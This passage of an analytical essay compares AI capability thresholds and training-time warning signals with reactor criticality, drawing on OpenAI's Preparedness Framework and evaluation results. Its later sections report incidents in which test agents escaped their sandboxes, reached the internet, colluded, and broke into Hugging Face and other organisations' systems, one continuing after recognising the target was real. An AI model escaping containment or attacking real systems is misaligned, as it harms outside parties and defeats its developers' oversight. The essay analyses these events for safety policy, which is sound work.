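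False-alarm testing is also harder at that scale. A frontier developer typically has one run of its largest model, with no blocked versions for comparison. Howe suggests building a library of blocked runs and writes that the recipe could in principle work at any scale. However, it is unclear what a developer would leave out to block a broad capability. Repetition is simple to remove from an artificial language, but the knowledge useful for a cyberattack overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

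A change in training methods can also disable an alarm. Howe found this in 466 grokking runs on arithmetic and image recognition. In the image experiments, the signal that best avoided false alarms gave a median warning of 10,400 steps under normal conditions. Its warning time collapsed when Howe altered the training in ways that changed the timing of learning, because it relied on background features that the alterations had also changed. A simpler signal kept working but was more prone to false alarms in look-alike cases. A third seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a planned retest it raised false alarms and turned out to be detecting mainly the changes to the training.

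In one set of arithmetic experiments, no alarm could keep its false alarm rate at or below 5 percent. The blocked networks showed more apparent progress than the successful ones did before their breakthrough.

*Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025), which partly agrees with Howe's work, uses the training settings and the statistics of the text to predict when these circuits form. This account fits the Pythia models, which shared their main settings and formed the circuits at the same time. Such a prediction can be made before training starts, much earlier than Howe's alarm, but it is the same for all 30 of Howe's identically configured models, so it cannot be used to rank them.

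The results conflict more over general-purpose signals, which would not require knowledge of the particular circuit. Hennick and Corlouer (2026) report mathematical signs of approaching change in four kinds of experiment, but Howe notes that they give no lead times or false-alarm rates. Howe cites the failed 34,200-step signal, which was of a similar general type, as a reason to want both, though that failure did not test Hennick and Corlouer's signals.

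### Overall loss

Developers already monitor one general-purpose signal, the pretraining loss, which is the average prediction error over a large body of text. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that this loss falls predictably as developers increase model size, data and computation. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is the same measure on a different scale.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures and proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most AI methods as harnessing intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If that is right, the loss tracks something close to the source of all a model's abilities.

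OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If loss is defined in the usual way, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 percent.

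METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then plotted the loss of 13 OpenAI models by release date and fitted two straight lines (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

This shows that OpenAI's newer models predict the company's code much better than the earlier trend implied. However, each point comes from a separate model release, so a sharp bend in the line is different from the sudden change during a single training run that Howe's alarms were meant to anticipate.

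The slow period also makes the later pace look faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI made most of its progress in post-training. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the loss fell by about 0.08, as much as the slower trend line falls in three and a half years.

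*gw's Shortform* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, offers a mundane explanation for the fall. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. On this view the fall is real but partly a catch-up, so extending the steep line would overestimate future progress. gw argues that METR should have considered this explanation, but does not claim that it is definitely true.

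The measurement could also contribute. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the average error per token, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's held-out sample was small.

### Why loss does not identify the next ability

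Loss averaged over all text can hide a large change in a rare skill. If a new ability raises the typical probability of the right token from 5 to 60 percent, but matters for only one token in 10,000, the overall loss falls by about 0.00025. That is less than OpenAI's models have recently gained in an average day. Repetition was common in the artificial language used in Howe's experiments, so the new ability did show up in the loss, though too late to be useful.

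No one has listed in advance which abilities will appear at which loss. Researchers have found that scores on some exams begin to rise once loss falls below a certain level, but they learned this from models that had already passed that level. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, without naming any. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's scale. So a falling loss curve, unlike an inverse count rate plot, has no end point known in advance.

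In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report that Pachocki acknowledges this gap, and also that developers are hard to compare and the lowest possible loss is unknown. They add that a company could manipulate its measured perplexity. A capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, because it would give that text zero probability. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but there are probably subtler ones.

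Pachocki also acknowledges that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns afterwards. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. The table gives the comparisons that 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, take from Kaplan's article. The capability score measures overall ability.

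| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Reference | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

Loss alone would have suggested that GPT-4.5 was more capable than o3. An alarm set just below GPT-4o's loss could have failed to go off for o3, even though o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, largely because of reinforcement learning.

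Models whose weights anyone can download also improve without a change in perplexity. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that the capability scores of reasoning models at constant perplexity rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' private models, especially if a limit on perplexity pushed those companies to put more effort into post-training.

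## Why a capability threshold has no fixed position

An operator can extend an inverse count rate plot to zero because every core becomes critical at k = 1. But the rod position at which this happens changes, sometimes by several inches within days, so the danger point can move in a reactor as well as in AI.

### The estimated critical position

At the University of Missouri Research Reactor, which makes medical isotopes, the critical rod height rises from 15.44 to 22.95 inches as xenon builds up (Peters, 2022, *Methodology for Accurately Predicating the Estimated Critical Rod Positions for Hot Startups*). Xenon-135 is a fission product that absorbs neutrons very strongly, so the rods have to come further out to compensate. Most of it forms from the decay of iodine-135, another fission product, so the amount in the core keeps rising for some hours after a shutdown before it falls. If the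 Missouri reactor shuts down unexpectedly after running long enough for its xenon to level off, no rod position would make it critical until staff refuel it or the xenon decays. Peters and Kutikkad (2018) developed methods for predicting whether the reactor can restart after an unplanned shutdown and, if so, where the rods will need to be.

Operators elsewhere make a similar calculation before each startup and call the result the estimated critical position. They begin with the rod position that would make the core critical at its normal temperature with no xenon. This position changes as the reactor uses up its fuel. Then they add up the effects on k of the xenon already present, the xenon still forming from iodine, the water temperature and, in some reactors, the boron dissolved in the water. Suppose xenon lowers k by 0.020 and cool water raises it by 0.005. The rods must then come out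 from there far enough to add 0.015, and the operators read that distance from a graph of how strongly the rods affect k at each height.

The standard specifications for the AP1000, the design of the two new reactors at Plant Vogtle, say that staff must verify the estimate within the four hours before criticality. NRC's *Changes related to Section 3.1.6, Control Bank Insertion Limits* (2014) explains that changes in xenon could make an older estimate substantially wrong. The rule does not require a last-minute calculation, because operators are busy just before criticality.

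Even a fresh estimate can be wrong, as happened on 27 June 1996, when a boiling-water reactor in Washington State became critical well before the position its engineers had calculated. The plant's own review, in Washington Public Power Supply System's *NRC Inspection Report 96-16, Additional Information* (1996), describes how the engineer who made the estimate thought it looked odd and asked colleagues to check it. Three calculations with the plant's software agreed, but all used the same default setting, which did not account for the decay of xenon during the shutdown. A colleague's rough estimate of the xenon did not fit these results, but the supervisor accepted them. The reviewers concluded that the engineers had concentrated on confirming the calculation and had not looked for possible faults in the software.

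After the operators had been withdrawing rods for more than three hours, the technical adviser in the control room warned, based on the neutron count, that the reactor seemed to be getting close to critical. The rods were still about 40 steps short of the earliest position the engineers considered acceptable for criticality. The operators paused, then continued so that they could record the readings at criticality. They began shutting the reactor down seven minutes after reaching it.

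The calculation was wrong about the rods, but the count still depended on k, and the reactor still became critical at k = 1. The staff could therefore discover the error without relying on the estimate.

### What corresponds to k = 1

A core's behaviour changes at k = 1, a point set by physics. No comparable change is known to occur inside a model when it reaches a capability threshold. People set that threshold by judging what level of ability would let someone do enough harm to justify stronger safeguards. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity either by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal, or by exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Two experts could agree about every flaw that Astra has exploited and still disagree about whether the affected systems amount to "many".

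Ability often increases gradually across a capability threshold. In ExploitBench, one of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model tries to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It can earn credit for up to 16 separate achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. Each additional achievement makes the model somewhat more useful to an attacker. The last one matters most, so the test gives full credit for it, but a company could reasonably want stronger safeguards several steps earlier.

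OpenAI attaches numbers to three of its biology tests and explains where the numbers come from. The tests serve as rough indicators of the Critical level in biology. Higher scores are better, and none of the scales is a percentage.

| What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | Basis for the threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble | 0.60 | Internal and outside expert guidance | 0.529 | 0.528 |
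| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| How well some bat viruses enter cells | 0.75 | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts | 0.43 | 0.42 |

OpenAI writes that setting such a threshold "is difficult" and that it expects to change both its methods and its thresholds as it learns more. A survey is a sensible way to set a threshold, but a model that scores 0.61 on the protein test will hardly differ from one that scores 0.59.

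An AI model is also measured against several thresholds at once, whereas a reactor core has only one k. OpenAI sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), for six in total. In September 2026, Astra was above the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and below all three of the biology indicators in the table.

### One model on both sides of a line

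A developer might decide that a model is dangerous if it completes the ten-step practice cyberattack at least half the time. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would complete the attack in 35 percent of attempts, so it would fall below this threshold.

Now an evaluator gives the same model a tool that detects a failed step and lets the model retry it once. If the retry is as likely to succeed as the first try, the chance of getting a step right rises to 99 percent, and the model completes the attack 90 percent of the time. This puts the model well above the threshold, although its weights are unchanged.

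No single score is the true one, because the danger in this example comes from the model together with its tools. Uranium fuel likewise has no k of its own. The same rods may be far from critical in air and close to critical in water, because k is a property of the whole arrangement of fuel, water, absorbers and temperature. (This comparison comes from none of the works named here.) But a reactor's operators control the arrangement and can list what is in it, whereas an outsider who gets hold of a model chooses the tools, and may choose ones that did not exist when the developer ran the test.

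The published results for Astra include a real case of this kind. One biology test asks models to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's indicative threshold is 36.4 percent, the score of a strong performer among 12 experts with doctorates. Astra scored 48 percent, or 63 percent after an adjustment for questions it refused to answer. Both scores are above the threshold, but if OpenAI had set it at 55 percent, whether Astra passed it would have depended on how the evaluator treated refusals.

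OpenAI handles this by judging a model in its stronger setup. Its description of the Critical level includes the phrase "with the right tools and access", and its published cybersecurity results for Astra come from a version with the access OpenAI plans to give defenders, not from the default product. This is cautious, because an attacker may find a way around the default product's restrictions. But "the right tools" also has no fixed meaning, because people keep building better ones.

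### Other ways the position moves

Developers can also change a model after testing it. Reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability, as o3's lead over GPT-4o showed. A low test result at one stage is therefore weak evidence of what the same model can do after more training.

OpenAI also tests versions of its models trained to help with everything, to see what the models can do without refusals. This does not always raise the score. The helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 on the protein test, against 0.40 for the ordinary version, and 0.45 on the test with bat viruses, against 0.42. Differences of this size in both directions suggest that a single result is uncertain by several hundredths, even before anyone builds better tools.

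A threshold's position also depends on how the test is graded. OpenAI found that the public grader for one cybersecurity test could not reliably identify which flaw a model had exploited, and that this capped scores. It added a second AI agent to examine the evidence. Anyone who had set a threshold using the old grader would have had to move it.

The position of a capability threshold depends partly on how much computing is spent when the model is used, including how many attempts the test allows. ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ends in a complete attack. If each attempt has an independent 20 percent chance of success, the chance of full credit is 67 percent. With 20 attempts it would be 99 percent. An attacker who can keep trying, and can tell when an attempt has worked, is effectively using a more capable system than one who can try only once.

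The capability a model gets from a given amount of computing also varies between models. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, though OpenAI warns that the model may have seen some of the old flaws used in the test during training. On 20 newer flaws, disclosed between June and August 2026, Astra produced complete attacks much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text.

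Because the Critical level refers to hardened systems, it depends partly on the people who harden them. During the test on fresh flaws, Astra found and used two others that nobody had known about, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. Once the maintainers fix them, those attacks will stop working on updated machines. Two repairs make little difference to the overall danger, but a large effort by defenders could reduce the harm done by a model with the same ability. The harm could also increase if attackers learn to use a model faster than defenders do.

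The harm a model could add also depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere. If a rival's model offers the same help without safeguards, one more such model may add little harm. Fortune (2025) reported that under OpenAI's April 2025 rules, the company might release a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This clause changes the safeguards that a threshold triggers, not the threshold's definition, but it could have the same effect on what the company does as moving the threshold.

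Developers can also redefine a threshold. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, when its models were far from most of the thresholds. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the tracked areas (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). In August 2026, with Astra possibly at the Critical level, it announced another revision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the revision to models nearing thresholds that mostly date from 2023.

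Some revision of thresholds is healthy. People who set a threshold three years before any model came near it probably got parts of it wrong, and keeping a bad definition for the sake of consistency would be silly. But a company that revises a threshold while its own product approaches it has an interest in the result, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the company corrected the threshold or loosened it. In the Washington State case, the next startup provided an outside check on the revised estimate, because the operators could see where the reactor actually became critical.

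### The self-improvement threshold

The Critical level for AI self-improvement is probably the hardest of OpenAI's thresholds to locate. Self-improvement here means a model's ability to speed up or take over the research that produces better models. OpenAI defines the level by two indicators, either of which is enough. The leading indicator is an AI agent that works as a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is AI producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

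One of the three main objections in *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that both indicators come too late. Six months at five times the old speed already amounts to two and a half years of progress at the old speed, and the post estimates the total at about three years. This assumes that the acceleration stops at exactly five times, which the post considers unlikely. The leading indicator also leaves little time, because the company waits until a model surpasses the best human researchers.

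Another objection is that progress is hard to measure. OpenAI does not define a generation of improvement, explain how to decide that two releases represent equal progress, or specify how many months "several" is. According to the post, even for the best-measured trend, the efficiency of pretraining methods, the plausible range is 4.5 to 14.3 months, a factor of three. Much recent progress has come from later stages of training, where measurement is worse, so a fivefold acceleration could be hard to distinguish from measurement error.

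The last objection is that OpenAI evaluates its own work. According to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked area in the GPT-5.5 safety report with no evaluation by an outside organisation. Biology and cybersecurity each had at least two.

Other organisations have set different thresholds for a similar danger. Anthropic used a twofold acceleration, according to the same post, and METR considered AI that speeds up researchers more than tenfold when it evaluated GPT-5. These figures measure slightly different things, since doubling a researcher's speed need not double the pace of progress. Even so, one would expect a range from two to more than ten if each group made a separate judgment about harm, but not if they were all measuring a physical quantity such as the critical point of one reactor core.

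The post proposes stopping when an independent body determines that a model's time horizon has passed two months. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. A good researcher needs roughly two months to write a paper for a leading AI conference. The post acknowledges that the number is somewhat arbitrary but defends having some concrete commitment.

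A threshold defined by a time horizon would be clearer. It would make disputes about whether a model had crossed the line easier to settle, and it would take that decision away from the company. The line would still move, because a model's time horizon depends on the tools and computing power the evaluator gives it. The time horizon would also be hard to measure, since someone has to find or build tasks that take people months.

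OpenAI's August announcement does not address these objections, but its lagging indicator has the advantage of measuring something that has already happened, so poor elicitation cannot hide it. Like a late alarm during training, however, the indicator leaves little time to act.

### Setting a margin

A developer who knows that the position of a capability threshold moves can act early. Nuclear plants allow a band on either side of the estimated critical position for errors in the calculation. Similarly, AI companies set alert thresholds below their main capability thresholds.

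The margin a developer needs depends on the tools the model might have. In the ten-step example, the developer wanted to know when the model would complete the attack half the time with a tool that allows one retry per step. A model reaches that point when it is about 74 percent reliable on each step. Without the tool, it would complete the attack only 5 percent of the time, so a developer who tests without tools must set the threshold at 5 percent instead of 50. If somebody later builds a tool that allows two retries, the threshold must drop to about half a percent.

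A margin can therefore cover the effects of tools the developer has tried, and perhaps of slightly better ones, but nobody can calculate a margin for tools that nobody has imagined. If the developer makes the margin very wide to be safe, the threshold may fall below the abilities of models already in ordinary use.

A company can also leave a margin by requiring less evidence before it acts. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it tightened security at once. It concluded later, by 1 September, that Astra met the definition. Acting on doubt avoids some of the trouble with vague definitions, because a company does not have to settle what "many" means before doing anything, but it still has to decide how much doubt is enough.

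### Limits on risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes starting from the harm. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. American aviation rules, for instance, allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. For AI, the threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

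The developer then maps how a model could lead to the harm, estimates the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and sets the capability threshold at that level. It uses the same analysis to choose safeguards that would keep the risk below the limit.

Suppose a regulator accepts at most one additional severe cyberattack a year, and 50 groups each attempt one attack a year. To stay within that limit, a model can raise each group's chance of success by at most 2 percentage points. If the model becomes cheaper and 200 groups start trying, the maximum increase falls to half a percentage point, so the acceptable level of capability falls even though the regulator's limit on risk is unchanged.

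In this scheme, the capability threshold resembles an estimated critical position because both depend on current conditions and must be recalculated when those conditions change. The limit on risk corresponds to k = 1. Koessler and colleagues do not draw this parallel, and it is imperfect because people choose the limit on risk, weighing harms against benefits and costs. Also, staff at the Washington State plant could see from the neutron count that their estimate was wrong, while a developer who underestimates the risk of a rare catastrophe may see nothing unusual until it happens.

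Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates too unreliable to decide anything alone, and they warn that a strict limit would give companies a reason to produce low numbers. They still think a limit stated beforehand has several advantages, including making it harder to argue afterwards that whatever risk a model poses is acceptable and avoiding committing companies to particular safeguards too early. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to go ahead. They think regulators, rather than companies, have the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable.

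The recommendation seems right, but it doesn't specify how often to redo the calculation. The NRC could settle on four hours because engineers know how fast xenon changes. Nobody has a comparable figure for how fast better tools, cheaper computing and rival models change what a given model can do.

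## How much room there is between crossing a threshold and harm

A reactor that has just become critical produces almost no heat, so its operators usually have time to correct a mistake, as they did in the Washington State case. An AI developer may also cross a threshold earlier than expected, and how much that matters depends on what can go wrong before somebody notices and stops it.

### Critical at almost no power

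A single fission releases very little energy. Bickel calculates in *Low Power Reactor Dynamics*, a training module for the NRC, that it takes about 31 billion fissions per second to produce one watt, so a core can be critical without warming noticeably.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Reactor Criticality* calls this stage zero-power criticality and explains that the reactor makes so little heat that it needs no coolant. Engineers turn on the coolant systems for the next stage, low-power criticality, and go to full power last. The early stages let them check that a new design behaves as predicted. For example, staff at Experimental Breeder Reactor-II in Idaho ran low-power tests in the mid-1960s before raising the power further.

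Mistakes are also less serious at low power. MIT's *Reactor Operation Without Feedback Effects*, another part of Bernard's lecture notes, gives the example of a small, sudden increase in k that raises the power by a quarter almost at once. This takes a reactor at 10 percent of its allowed power to 12.5 percent, which hardly matters, but it takes one at 90 percent to 112.5 percent, which is a serious problem.

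### Delayed neutrons

Low power is reassuring because it usually can't turn into high power before anyone reacts, since a few neutrons arrive late and slow the rise.

Most neutrons appear at the moment of fission, and engineers call them prompt. A prompt neutron slows down and causes another fission in about 0.0001 seconds, which is too fast for a person or a machine to control. But some fragments of split nuclei release a neutron only after they decay. In a typical reactor cooled by ordinary water, these delayed neutrons make up a fraction of 0.0065, and their average lifetime is 12.2 seconds. The MIT notes work out the average for 100,000 neutrons:

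(99,350 × 0.0001 + 650 × 12.2) / 100,000 ≈ 0.079 seconds

Delayed neutrons, which are fewer than one in a hundred, make the average neutron lifetime about 800 times longer. If the power grew by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 0.0001 seconds, it would rise 22,026-fold in a thousandth of a second. If it grew by the same factor every 0.079 seconds, it would rise by only 1.3 percent in a thousandth of a second.

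This protection has a limit. The table follows 10,000 neutrons through one generation, starting from a critical reactor.

| k after the change | Prompt neutrons | Delayed neutrons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 9,935 | 65 | 10,000 |
| 1.003 | 9,968 | 65 | 10,033 |
| 1.010 | 10,032 | 66 | 10,098 |

In the first two rows, there are fewer than 10,000 prompt neutrons, so the reaction cannot keep going until the delayed ones appear. In the last row, the prompt neutrons alone are enough to sustain it, and the power rises uncontrollably. The change happens at a k of about 1.0065. Fermi stayed well below this limit at Chicago, and operators are supposed to use only a small part of the margin between it and k = 1.

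Delayed neutrons also slow the reactor's response when operators want to lower the power, so they have to plan ahead. In another MIT example, the power keeps rising for ten seconds after the control rods start moving back in, because fragments from earlier fissions are still releasing neutrons.

### Temperature feedback and the Oak Ridge calculation

Once a reactor produces significant heat, the heat usually limits the power. According to *Reactivity Coefficients*, a text for nuclear plant trainees, hotter fuel lowers k at once, while the water around the fuel takes several seconds to warm up and have its own effect. The power stops rising when these effects have cancelled the excess in k, and it stays there unless somebody raises k again.

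This feedback depends on heat, so it is absent at the start of a runaway. Engel and colleagues calculated what would happen in the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment if all three control rods withdrew together without stopping. When k reached 1, the power was about two thousandths of a watt. After another 7.5 seconds it had reached 15 megawatts, more than seven billion times as much.

By then the rods had added about 0.6 percent to k, close to the 0.65 percent at which a typical reactor stops depending on delayed neutrons. Power was nearly tripling every tenth of a second, but the fuel had warmed by less than 2°F, so feedback had cancelled almost none of the increase in k.

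The reactor had no automatic shutdown triggered by how fast power rose, but it had one triggered when power reached 15 megawatts. In the calculation, two of the three rods began to drop a tenth of a second later, and the resulting temperatures did no damage. Without the safety system, the fuel would have become intolerably hot because the rods would have kept moving out after the first surge, which alone would not have overheated the fuel.

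A person could hardly have understood the readings and acted within 7.5 seconds, but that was plenty of time for equipment already in place. Bickel recommends several layers of such equipment: an alarm if operators raise k too fast, a block on raising it further, and an automatic shutdown if the rate becomes excessive.

### What would correspond to power

A model can have a dangerous capability without doing any harm. For harm to happen, a person must be able to run the model, or the model must run as an agent that can take actions on computers. That person or agent must then use the capability against someone.

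On this view, an unreleased model resembles a reactor that is critical at low power, though no source named here makes this comparison. Few people can run the model, and the developer can watch what they do and switch the model off. If this view is right, crossing a capability threshold during training is tolerable as long as the developer finds out before release.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because a reactor's power has to pass through every level as it rises, while a model's access can jump, for example from no internet connection to a full one in a single step. A developer can also be wrong about how much access a model has, as two companies discovered in 2026.

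### Harm from models in testing

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a break-in driven mainly by a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had begun training several such models in May and June. In many training tasks, it did not give agents internet access or a way to communicate, but they found ways to get both. One agent reached the internet on 26 May.

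In July, OpenAI tested the models' cyberattack abilities. Agents that were stuck on very hard tasks got out of the test environment again and looked for answers elsewhere. By 11 July they were inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended internet access.

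The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that staff did not notice the agents' collusion for weeks. OpenAI's later account differs slightly and is in some ways worse. One team had seen an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise how significant the team's observation was. The company fixed that problem and restarted the tests.

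Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations in total. The prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model put harmful software online, and it ran on 15 real computers.

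Anthropic says that no model deliberately tried to escape, and regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That seems a fair description of the cause, although one model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. An internal research model, the newest of the three involved, stopped when it concluded the same. How much room a developer has depends less on the cause than on the result, which was that a model had outside access when the developer believed it had none.

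Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which OpenAI paused a pre-release model that had left its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed more cases on a single day in August.

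OpenAI says the break-in did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products. The damage was small in large part because the agents had limited aims. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Agents with the same access and a more destructive goal could presumably have done more, so the small damage is weak evidence that unreleased models are at low power.

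The models were also more dangerous in these tests than they would have been on release. Both companies had left out safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure everything the models could do. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during this kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what happened.

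Reactor operators can take measurements without adding risk, because counting neutrons does not raise the power. But an AI evaluator who wants to know whether a model can carry out an attack often has to let it try. This is safe only if the test environment contains the model, and the models that most need testing are also the most likely to escape.

There was even something like feedback in the wrong direction. A hotter core usually pushes its own power down. At OpenAI, the agents shared what they found, so one agent's success made the next one's easier. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data, but not enough to end the intrusion. (OpenAI does not compare any of this with a reactor.)

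### Internal use and stolen weights

Developers also use unreleased models for their own work. OpenAI says that before the incident it was monitoring a significant majority of its staff's use of coding agents. An agent that helps write a company's software may have access to internal systems that no customer could reach. It can have this access even with few users, so whether a model has been released is a poor measure of how much harm it could do.

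Theft of the weights would remove all of the developer's control, whatever its plans for releasing the model. A thief could run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to train away its refusals. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it, which makes sense only if the weights themselves are a hazard. The agents had also gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, so its internal defences were too weak to stop a capable intruder.

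### How long it takes to find out

Developers need time to test a model, work out what the results mean and respond. Astra gives a rough idea of how long it can take to interpret the results. Up to 25 days passed between OpenAI's announcement that it could not rule out the Critical level and its conclusion that the model had reached it.

Agents can act much faster than a company can judge their abilities. At OpenAI, agents regained unintended internet access on 8 July and were running code on Hugging Face's servers three days later. One interval measures how long it takes to judge an ability and the other how long an incident took to unfold, but a company that waited for a firm judgement before adding protection could easily be too late.

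Some of the delay in 2026 was unrelated to the difficulty of testing. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, though evidence of the earliest, from April, had been in its records for about three months. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had such monitors at the time but was not running them on these tests.

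Slow evaluation is a bigger problem if training continues in the meantime. Suppose a run lasts 16 weeks and each full assessment takes 25 days. By the time the results for a checkpoint arrive, training will have advanced by more than a fifth of the run, so even a correct assessment of that checkpoint may be wrong about the current model.

Operators avoid the equivalent mistake by keeping the rods still until the count settles. A developer could do the same by pausing training during each assessment, but four such pauses would add about 14 weeks and nearly double the length of the run. Automated tests can be much quicker, and a developer might reserve the long assessments for when the quick tests leave real doubt. These figures are illustrative, because the right interval depends on how fast the capability is growing.

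### Pausing a run

Stopping training is technically easy. Engineers save a checkpoint and halt the run, and they can resume it later. No equivalent of delayed neutrons keeps the model's capability rising after the run stops, because only the training software changes the weights. But agents already running the model continue, so the developer has to stop them separately.

OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and later paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, while staff did smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. OpenAI says this came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic stopped all its cyberattack evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records.

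So large developers can stop when they have a strong enough reason. But both companies acted after outsiders had been harmed. In late May, OpenAI had only an odd observation by one team, and it did not pause. Someone who proposes halting a run because of a precursor will usually have similarly little evidence. Halting would certainly set the company back, while the danger it might prevent is uncertain and mostly to other people, and competitors may keep training. I suspect this is a larger obstacle than any technical problem.

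Rules written beforehand can make the decision easier. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown with no human involved, much as the rods at Oak Ridge would have dropped automatically at 15 megawatts. Half an hour would have been quick enough in July, when the warning OpenAI says it could have had would have come more than a day ahead, but it might be too slow for a faster attack.

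### AI research done by AI

The time available could shrink if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. People disagree about how much it would shrink, mostly because they disagree about what limits research.

The argument for a large effect is that better models would do research faster and so produce still better models sooner. Suppose one generation of improvement takes 12 months, and each new generation doubles the speed of research. The next generation would take 6 months and the one after that 3, and the whole series would fit within two years, however many generations followed. A developer that needed eight weeks to prepare safeguards would have ample time at first but soon too little.

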